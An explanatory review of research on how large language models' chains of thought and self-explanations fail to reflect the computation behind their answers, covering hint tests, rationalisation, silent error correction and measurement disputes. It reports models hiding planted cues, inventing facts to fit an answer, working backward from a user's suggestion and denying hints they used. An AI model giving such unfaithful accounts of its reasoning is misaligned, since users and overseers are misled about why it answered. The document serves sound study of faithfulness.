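# Hallucination, opacity and unfaithfulness in the explanations of large language models

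## What counts as an LLM explanation, and three ways it fails

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them medical, legal and financial questions. The answer alone is often not enough. A doctor wants to know what a suggested diagnosis rests on, and a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "explanation" for an account of how and why a model produced a given output. A textbook proof that an answer is right does not meet this demanding definition, because it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

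### From prompt to activations to text

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two kinds of layer: attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process information within each position. In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the operation as

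$$\mathbf{Z} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)\mathbf{V}$$

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_q is the length of a query. In words: each position receives a weighted sum of the values, and the weights depend on how well its query matches the keys.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The model doesn't put its computation within a single pass into words, but the words it has already written go back in as input and can change what it writes next.

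### Four explanation strategies

When a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and told to "think step by step", it will typically write that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. The reasoning text before the answer is called a chain of thought. Models write one when the prompt asks for it or when developers have trained them to reason unprompted. Readers naturally assume that the steps show how the model reached its answer, and researchers do too. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classifies chain of thought as "intrinsic interpretability", its category for models that people can understand by design. Barez and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, proposed a method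 or a safety argument that relied on the chain accurately describing the model's computation.

A user can also ask the model for reasons after it has answered. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call both kinds of text self-explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). Unlike reasons written before the answer, those written afterwards cannot have influenced it.

In retrieval with citations, the system fetches passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer with references attached to its statements. A reader who sees a reference will assume that the passage supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it. The reader can check the first assumption by opening the source, but that doesn't show whether the second is true, which is the question of citation faithfulness. Chaduvula,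 Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explaining such an answer requires tracing how the retrieved evidence influenced it, which a link alone doesn't show.

The third strategy is to read the messages that several agents exchange. An LLM agent is a model that runs in a loop. It takes an action, often a call to a tool such as a search engine or a database, receives a result, and continues. Chaduvula and colleagues call one run a trajectory, in which each step consists of the agent's internal state, its action and the observation it gets back, and success or failure is a property of the whole run. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and send each other messages; one might plan, another search and another criticise. The system produces a result, the messages and, if the developers logged it, an execution trace, which is the recorded sequence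 of messages, tool calls, tool results and actions. The reasons given in the messages may not be the ones the decision rests on. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that self-reported reasoning can diverge from what drove an agent's behaviour, especially where tool results or memory updates dominate the later steps. A logged tool call is better evidence than a message, since the software records it whether or not an agent mentions it.

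Probing examines a model's activations instead of the explanations it writes. A probe is a small model that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the text is about a crime. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They trained it together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description, and they scored each description by how close the rebuilt activation came to the original. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and readers are likely to take the descriptions for Claude's thoughts. Even a successful simple probe shows only that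 the activations contain some information, which the model may never have used.

### Hallucination, unfaithfulness and opacity

A hallucination is a statement in the output that is false or that its purported source does not support. Lindsey and colleagues trace hallucination to pre-training, which rewards a model for guessing plausible continuations. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued with pickleball. The model had no information about any Michael Batkin, so a random sport was a reasonable guess. An invented detail is called a confabulation when it serves as a reason or as a description of the model's state. Anthropic gives an example from its own verbalizer, whose output wrongly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

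Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what caused the output. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) apply to LLMs Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning. They also point out that faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's outputs to check explanations against, the way a fact-checker can check a claim about Texas against an atlas.

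Papers often treat hallucination and unfaithfulness as the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "the problem of hallucination" for both wrong answers and stated reasoning that did not cause the output. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) distinguishes truthfulness, which is agreement with external facts or a source text, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's actual process. Herrera's usage is better because the two need different checks and, as the next example shows, either can fail without the other.

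Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a particular reader, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues imagine a medical explanation full of technical terms that impresses a layperson, while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Plausibility is not a fault, but it makes the other faults hard to see. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even though its answers were wrong. This is partly because developers optimise models to produce coherent and helpful text, and partly because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An explanation can also be fairly faithful but implausible to most readers, such as a diagram of a model's internal mechanisms that convinces only the few specialists who can read it.

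Pipeline opacity means that the steps that shaped an output are withheld, unrecorded or unreadable, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. A company withholds steps when it hides its model's reasoning text, and a system leaves them unrecorded when it discards tool results. Activations can be inspected, but as raw numbers they are unreadable. Herrera adopts a distinction from Boge that bears on how much of this opacity can be repaired. Opacity of training comes from choices about data and settings and is often reducible. Opacity of representation comes from the way neural networks encode knowledge in weights and activations, and Boge considers it irreducible. An explanation from an opaque system may still be true and faithful, but the reader has no way to find out.

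### One question, four explanations

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. They then traced the computation through features, which are components of the activations that often match a recognisable concept, and found a group of features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. To confirm that the model used this step, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.

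In each case, a hypothetical user has asked for reasons. The explanations in the table are invented, and so is the model that had memorised its answer. The Texas and California steps come from the experiment.

| | The reasons are real | The reasons are not real |
|---|---|---|
| The claims are true | Answer: Austin. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The model computed Texas on the way. | Answer: Austin. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The model had memorised the pair Dallas and Austin and computed no state. |
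| The claims are false | Answer: Sacramento. "Dallas is in California, and the capital of California is Sacramento." The model computed California on the way. | Answer: Sacramento. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Sacramento." The model computed California on the way. |

"Claims" here means claims about the subject, in this case geography. A false claim about the model's own workings belongs to the columns.

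A reader can find the row with an atlas, but neither an atlas nor close reading can identify the column, because the two upper cells contain the same sentence. Lindsey and colleagues could tell those cells apart only because they had access to the model's activations and could alter them, and even they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person using a chat product has no access to the activations. Opacity therefore adds to the other two faults by preventing the reader from telling which cell an explanation is in.

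Which cell is worse depends on what the reader needs. Either of the upper cells serves a traveller well. An engineer who has to repair the model would prefer the faithful but false explanation at the lower left, because it shows which error in the model to correct.

The cases in the right-hand column have been observed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and when the researchers asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The arithmetic in that description is correct, but the traced computation was different. One pathway estimated that the total was near 92, while another used a memorised table for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to fix the last digit at 5. An example of a false claim with an unreal reason comes from a problem that required calculating cos(23423) and multiplying it by 5. The prompt included a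 person's suggestion that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although the true value, in radians, is about 0.755. It had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues make faithfulness more precise by requiring that an explanation describe a "correct causal abstraction" of the model's computation, a simplified picture whose causes and effects match the real ones. They break this requirement down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The triangle problem shows what each excludes.

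Causal relevance means that each written step affects the answer. If someone replaces the line "c = 13 cm" with its negation and the model still concludes 30 cm, the line did not affect the answer. The failure can also be visible without editing the steps. Barez and colleagues describe a chain in which the model computes the hypotenuse as 16 and, a few lines later, adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". Using the computed value of 16 would give 33, but the model gets 30, so it did some of the work without writing it down.

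Causal dependence means that the stated reasoning produces the conclusion. If a prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may work through Pythagoras correctly, then copy the planted line into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from. The explanation lacks causal dependence because the correct geometry did not produce the answer. Experiments have found that models often don't mention such hints.

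An explanation is complete if it discloses every critical cause. The chain with the planted line also fails this test, because it omits the hint. Incompleteness can be subtler. Since 5, 12, 13 is a well-known triple, a model might recall the 13 while also calculating it, with both contributing to the answer, but write down only the calculation. Each step would matter and the conclusion would depend on the steps, but part of the cause would be missing. Barez and colleagues call such a chain "lossy, not false", and treat hidden shortcuts of this kind more leniently than planted hints.

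Soundness means that the reasoning meets the standards of its field, here geometry. A model that takes the hypotenuse to be 5 + 12 = 17 and answers 34 cm reasons unsoundly, but its chain accurately records the calculation if that is how it reached 34 cm. Barez and colleagues write that soundness "is not a strict requirement", because the model can itself reason incorrectly, but they contradict this by calling the four conditions jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, the California explanation in the table could not count as faithful, and Herrewijnen and colleagues would be wrong to say that an incorrect prediction can come with a faithful explanation. It seems cleaner to judge faithfulness by relevance, dependence and completeness, and to treat soundness as a merit of the reasoning that the explanation describes.

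Barez and colleagues respond to the objection that this asks too much, since people rationalise their decisions too and nobody demands a causal record of their thoughts. They reply that in critical fields others can cross-examine a person's account against documents and licences, that training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its text, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way that nobody can inspect a mind. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people read self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, whatever their origin, though they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. A good argument may well be enough for a doctor weighing a diagnosis, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the model will make the same decision for the next patient.

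The standard also does not require an explanation to report every internal step. It can leave out the individual multiplications behind "30 cm", for example, because Barez and colleagues accept an idealised causal model that omits whatever is unimportant. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. The explanation in the upper left cell omits the direct connection, but this looks harmless because swapping Texas for California was enough to change the answer. Other cases will be less clear, because Barez and colleagues set no threshold for how strong an influence must be before omitting it makes an explanation unfaithful.

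## How a chain of thought departs from the computation behind the answer

An experimenter who doesn't know the true reasons for a model's answers can add one herself. In a hint test, she gives the model a prompt with a cue that favours one answer, checks whether the model switches to that answer, and then looks for the cue in the chain of thought. Most published claims about unfaithful chains rest on hint tests. Researchers can find other departures without planting a cue. They can see in the text when an error disappears halfway through a calculation, but they need the model's activations to detect a shortcut it never wrote down.

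### Planted cues that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. When the bias led to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

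The fall in accuracy shows that the order of the options changed the answers, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the order is incomplete. Barez and colleagues also find that the chain lacks causal relevance and causal dependence. If a model will argue for whichever letter the pattern favours, it does not reach its answer through the argument.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote chains of thought only because the prompt asked for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models, trained to reason at length, by planting an answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

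It is easy to misread these percentages without knowing what they are percentages of. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the general form of the calculation, though Chen and colleagues' own version may differ in detail. The model first answers a question without any hint. The experimenter then picks one of the other options at random, call it L_h, and adds a hint h in its favour, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is L_h. The model writes a new chain c_h and gives a new answer ŷ_h. Only the cases where the new answer is the hinted one count:

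$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\#\{\hat{y}_h = L_h \text{ and } c_h \text{ mentions } h\}}{\#\{\hat{y}_h = L_h\}}$$

Suppose the experimenter asks 1,000 questions and the hint moves 200 answers to the hinted option. If 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the rate is 25%. The calculation excludes the other 800 questions, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model follows hints or show that three quarters of its ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

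Measuring how often chains mention a hint also requires deciding what counts as a mention. A search for the word "professor" would accept a chain that brings up the professor only in a closing check, so Zaman and Srivastava had a second language model judge whether each chain conveyed the hint. The judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. They computed the rate to criticise it, since they think a chain may omit the hint only because any short account has to leave things out.

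When a model uses a hint to choose its answer but doesn't mention the hint in its chain of thought, the chain is unfaithful. This omission is not a hallucination, and every sentence in the chain may be true. If the hint favours the right option, the model can write a flawless derivation that had nothing to do with its choice. No flawless derivation exists for a wrong option, so the model has to state something false or take a step that doesn't follow, and the chain then contains invented reasons in addition to leaving out the hint.

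Some models have even denied that the cue was there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using the hint. This confabulation does more damage than silence, because it gives readers who might otherwise have suspected a hint a reason to stop looking for one.

### The thinking text and the answer

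Reasoning models write a long "thinking" passage and then an answer to the user. A model can acknowledge a hint in one of these texts and leave it out of the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each hint favoured a wrong answer. Of roughly 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the hinted answer, and Young searched both texts of each for keywords associated with the hint.

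In 5,820 cases (55.4%) the keywords appeared in the thinking text and not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and in the answer alone in only 0.5%. The share that appeared in the thinking text alone varied with the kind of hint:

| Hint | What the keywords refer to | Cases where the model gave the hinted answer | Keywords in the thinking text only |
|---|---|---|---|
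| Consistency | An earlier answer | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unethical | Leaked or stolen information | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Grader | The scoring of the answer | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | A tag or source attached to the question | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | A pattern or sequence | 186 | 40.9% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a professor or expert | 2,037 | 38.7% |

When models followed the professor, both their thinking and their answer usually mentioned it (58.8% of cases). When they used leaked information, the answer mostly left it out. The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned the hint was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 hinted answers contained a keyword.

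If these counts are right, how complete an explanation is depends on whether the user takes the thinking text or the answer as the explanation. The hint may appear in the thinking text but not in the answer below it, so a user who sees only the answer gets an incomplete account.

The counts are rough, though. Young's keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", so a physics solution that mentions a light source would count as acknowledging a metadata hint. Such matches are more likely in thinking texts than in short answers, because thinking texts typically run to thousands of tokens. Young points out that a keyword search also errs in the other direction, by missing paraphrases like "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". The 10,506 cases include every response that matches the hinted wrong option, and on hard questions some of those will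 be mistakes that the model would have made without any hint. The thinking texts probably do acknowledge hints more often than the answers, given how rarely the keywords appeared in the answer alone. But the 88% of thinking texts that contain a keyword is not comparable with Chen and colleagues' 25% and 39%, because a keyword anywhere in a long text is a far easier standard to meet than an acknowledgement that a judge accepts.

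### Rationalisation without a planted cue

All of these experiments were designed to induce rationalisation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also rationalise when given plain yes-or-no questions. They built 7,400 pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about things like the areas of counties and the lengths of books, and collected ten chains of thought for each question. A model that reasons its way to the answer should say yes to one question in the pair and no to the other.

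Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro contradicted itself about the lengths of two novels. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, it tended to answer yes, and in seven of ten chains it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*, it also answered yes, but gave *The Great Hunt* around 600 pages in all ten chains. It gave *House of Leaves* around 700 pages throughout. Each chain makes sense on its own, so a reader has to see chains for both questions to tell that the page count changed to fit the answer.

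The shifting page count is a hallucination. If Arcuschin and colleagues are right, the answer came from a bias towards "yes" on questions of this type, which the model had before it wrote down any page count. The chain of thought fails on causal dependence because the page count does not produce the answer, and on completeness because it does not mention the bias.

They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the direction of the lean. They read the chains for 227 flagged pairs by hand and found altered facts in 92.0% of the pairs from ChatGPT-4o and 80.4% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 84.4% of its pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking instead wrote the same reasoning for both questions and failed to reverse the final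 yes or no, so the answer contradicted the reasoning above it. This failure of causal dependence required no invented facts and is visible in the text itself.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the altered-fact pairs might not show rationalisation. A change in wording might change which page count the model recalls, and the recalled number might then determine the answer. The chain would then be false but faithful, like the explanation in the earlier table that put Dallas in California. They offer three pieces of evidence against this reading. Models sometimes keep a fact constant across their chains for one question but vary it across their chains for the reversed question, as Gemini's page counts suggest. The lean towards yes or no also holds across whole templates of questions, which scattered errors of recall wouldn't easily explain. Finally, probes could partly predict the lean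 from the activations before the reasoning began. This evidence makes rationalisation the likelier explanation, though they say they have not definitively established the direction of causation. They also stress that most responses were faithful for every model they tested.

### Errors that vanish and steps that are missing

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked inside single chains. In one of their problems, a banana tree has 100 bananas left after Raj cut some. Raj has eaten 70 and has "twice as many remaining in his basket", and the question is how many bananas the tree had at first. OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned as follows, in condensed form:

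1. Let x be the number at first. Raj cut x − 100.
2. Let y be the number in the basket. Then y = 2 × y.
3. The bananas that Raj took are x − 100 = 70 + y.
4. Since he has twice as many in the basket as he has eaten, y = 2 × 70 = 140.
5. So x − 100 = 210, and x = 310.

The answer is correct, but the equation in step 2 is wrong. It holds only if y is 0, and carrying it through would give 170. In step 4 the model uses the right relation without acknowledging the change. Arcuschin and colleagues call this a restoration error, a mistake that the model silently corrects.

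Barez and colleagues hold that silent correction breaks causal relevance, completeness and soundness. The banana chain clearly fails on causal relevance, since deleting the equation in step 2 changes nothing. It is only slightly incomplete, because step 4 gives the right relation and the reason for it. The rest of the chain is therefore a full derivation, and all that is missing is a statement that step 2 was wrong. The error reads like a slip of notation. The failure is more serious in the previous section's chain, where the hypotenuse changes from an invented 16 to the correct 13, because nothing in the text shows where 13 came from.

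Restoration errors, in which a model silently repairs a mistake in its reasoning, were rare. The experiment covered five models without extended thinking and counted only correct answers, because a wrong answer makes it hard to tell an unfaithful step from a plain mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, checked the steps for silent repairs. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, these errors appeared in at most 0.12% of any model's correct answers. On the harder MATH set, the rates ranged from 0.44% for DeepSeek V3 to 2.07% for Llama 3.3 70B. Barez and colleagues cite this work for the claim that such errors "appear frequently in multi-step maths problems", but the rates are too low to support "frequently", even though Arcuschin and colleagues regard them as a lower bound.

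The likely cause is that the benchmark questions and their answers were in the models' training data. Arcuschin and colleagues found no restoration errors beyond cases of such probable contamination. A model that has memorized the answer 310 can write a broken derivation and still end at 310. If that happened, the chain of thought leaves out the memorized answer that produced the result.

Memory doesn't seem to account for unexplained leaps. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition, and searched the correct solutions for clearly illogical steps that the model never acknowledged as illogical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking flagged candidate steps, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Such steps appeared in 13 of 69 correct solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and in 5 of 114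 with it. They appeared in 3 of 81 correct solutions from DeepSeek V3 and 2 of 172 from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

One of the problems, from December 2024, asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 2 + 12 = 14, and noted that 14 is 4 × 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The correct answer is n = 1, but the model had tried only one case with n of 2 or more. The chain contains no examination of the constraints, so the model invented that claim, and the chain omits whatever led the model to n = 1. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation because the exam took place after the stated end of the training data for every model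 in the study. Manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 leaps that the model had flagged in its own solutions to problems from that exam.

A leap may conceal competent reasoning that the model carried out without writing it down, or it may cover a guess. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had leapt to a correct answer and had it solve each one twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a leap, and only 5 of those were correct. Of the 9 without a leap, 8 were correct. If the model had been working out the answers silently, the solutions with leaps should have been correct much more often. On these problems, at least, a leap looks more like a guess that the model presented as a proof.

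When asked in a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked 17 of its 21 illogical steps as illogical, along with 88 of the roughly 1,240 other steps in its solutions. This shows that the model can often detect its errors on rereading, but not that it was aware of them while writing, because the computation that detects an error in finished text need not have run while the model was producing it. Arcuschin and colleagues take the result as a sign that the stronger models are aware of their errors, but they concede this point when they suggest that models may use different internal circuits for generating and evaluating solutions.

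### Shortcuts that never reach the text

Readers can find an error that disappears before the answer by checking the steps, and experimenters can detect the influence of a planted cue by removing it. Neither method helps when the chain is coherent but the model computed the answer in a different way. The only methods Barez and colleagues list for detecting these latent shortcuts are ones that look inside the model.

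The clearest examples are the two from Claude 3.5 Haiku in the previous section, the sum 36 + 59 and the cosine problem. Barez and colleagues classify the model's account of the sum as a failure of completeness because it leaves out the memorised table, and they regard such shortcuts as making a chain lossy but not false. That seems too lenient here, because the model also confabulated a carrying step that doesn't appear in the traced computation. If it had written only "I added the two numbers", it would have omitted just as much without inventing anything.

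The model explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had answered. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", that text might well have shaped the answer of 95. The example shows that a model's report on its own arithmetic can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

The cosine problem doesn't have this weakness, because the model wrote its false cosine of 0.8 before it gave the answer. The text multiplies 0.8 by 5 to get the suggested answer of 4, but the model had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8. This is a failure of causal dependence, because the step that supposedly justifies the conclusion was derived from it. Editing the text might not expose this. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.7, the model might well write 3.5, and the step would then look causally relevant. A calculator can show that the invented value of 0.8 is false, but finding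 the value's omitted origin took access to the activations. If the suggestion had been 3.78, which is about five times the true cosine, the chain would have contained no false number, and the backward step would have been just as hidden.

A few traced cases show that a coherent chain of thought can accompany a computation different from the one it describes. How often this happens is unknown, because tracing is laborious and gives satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. Wang (2026) nevertheless argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should by default study a model's hidden states and treat the written chain as a partial interface to them, though Wang expects this default to fail on some tasks.

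### How much research relies on faithful chains

These departures matter mostly to people who use the chain as evidence of how the model works, and less to those who only want the answer. Many researchers use the chain this way. A survey by Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and sorted them into five levels. Papers in the lowest level make no claim about interpretability, and those in the second use the word only as decoration. Papers in the third show chains to people as explanations but build nothing on them (15.2% of the total). In the fourth, a component of the method treats the chain as an account of the model's process, for example by diagnosing the model's errors from it (18.6%). In the highest, a safety argument or a case for deployment relies on the chain (3.1%). The top two levels, which use the chain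 as evidence of how the model works, contain 217 papers.

The sorting depended on whether any of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation. If none would, the paper belonged in one of the lower levels.

GPT-4o sorted the papers using excerpts of up to 12,000 characters rather than the full text. To check its labels, the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing them. Their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80.0% of these papers. This measure is lenient because the boundary between relying on the chain and merely displaying it falls between two neighbouring levels, so the two labels could be on opposite sides of it and still count as agreement.

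Barez and colleagues report a false positive rate of 14.3%, where a false positive is a paper that GPT-4o put in the top two levels and the human annotator put in the bottom two. They also report that GPT-4o placed 10 of the 100 papers in the top two levels when the annotator did not. If it placed about 22 of the 100 there, as its overall rate suggests, then the annotator rejected nearly half of its positive labels. Most of the disputed papers used chains inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without explicitly claiming that the chains made the model interpretable. A count of explicit claims alone should therefore be well below 217, though a figure close to 217 is defensible if tacit reliance also counts.

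For medicine, robotics, and law and finance, the researchers added further automated and manual checks, aiming for 100% precision, but they don't make clear whether those checks covered each paper's level or only its field. The top two levels contain 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. These samples are small, but the medical share, 40%, is nearly twice the overall share. Barez and colleagues worry that in medicine a chain of thought could justify a recommendation while leaving out the spurious correlation that produced it.

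## How chain-of-thought faithfulness is tested, and why results disagree

Researchers test a chain of thought for faithfulness in three main ways. They plant a hint and check whether the chain includes it, they edit the chain and check whether the answer changes, or they use the model's activations to estimate when it settled on an answer. These tests measure different things, so the same chain can pass one and fail another. Results also vary widely within a single kind of test. In hint tests of DeepSeek-R1 alone, the rate at which the hint was acknowledged has ranged from under 2% to almost 95%.

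### Hint tests and their judges

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) returns to the hint test that produced the previous section's keyword counts, this time using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The test covered 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Young kept only the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Five of the six hints add text to the prompt, and these produced 10,276 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had almost no linear relation to model size.

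A different judge would have produced different rates. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases in two other ways. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models reviewed the chains where the search had found nothing, the rate rose to 82.6%.

Much of this gap comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. For the search, a passing mention was enough. Sonnet had to decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the chain relies on it to reach the answer. The two standards come apart most when the hint cites a Stanford professor:

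| Hint | Cases | Search plus panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Young concludes from Sonnet's column that models are least open about social pressure, which here means the professor and the earlier answer. In the other column, models are most open about the professor. The chains nearly always mention the professor, but the two methods differ on whether a mention is enough to count as openness.

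The ranking of the models also changes with the scoring method, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes first by search plus panel (98.9%) and seventh by Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, from the research institute AI2, comes ninth by search plus panel and third by Sonnet. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. Both methods rank Seed-1.6-Flash last. But a developer who followed Young's advice to choose models with demonstrated faithfulness could choose different models depending on the scoring method.

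DeepSeek-R1 has been tested this way more than most models. With Sonnet as the judge, its faithfulness rate was 74.8%, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young offers three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and Chen's judge probably applied a narrower definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans, whose work Barez and colleagues cite, found a rate of 59%. Young also reports that Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness percentage for R1 therefore means little without knowing which hints and which judge produced it.

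Errors can also arise before the judge reads anything. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can be enough to change its prediction. Some switches to the hinted answer may therefore be accidental, especially on hard questions. The smallest model in the study, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got only 49.2% of the GPQA questions right without any hint. If such a model switches to the hinted answer by chance, the hint had no influence, yet the test counts the chain of thought as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Rerunning the questions with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how often this happens.

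If the switches are real and the judge is reliable, a low rate shows that chains leave out something that changed the answer. But as Barez and colleagues note, a high rate doesn't show that the other steps in the chain affected the answer, or that the chain disclosed causes other than the one the experimenter planted.

### Editing the chain

A perturbation test changes the model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. The experimenter deletes, corrupts or paraphrases part of a finished chain of thought, then has the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model apparently didn't need the altered part.

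Lanham and colleagues (2023) established the method of editing a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut Claude models' chains short, inserted mistakes and reworded explanations. According to Young, they found that how much the chain influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that √144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its chain.

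If a model gives the same answer after a written step is removed, it could do without the step, but it may still have used the step when it was there and recalled the fact from memory when it wasn't. Barez and colleagues describe such redundancy as common in LLMs. A model can therefore score badly on this test just because it can reach the answer in more than one way.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. An edited chain may be text the model would never have written, and Barez and colleagues concede that such strange text may make the model behave unpredictably, whether or not the deleted step mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a similar problem for tests that edit the prompt, since unnatural wording can even make a model refuse to answer.

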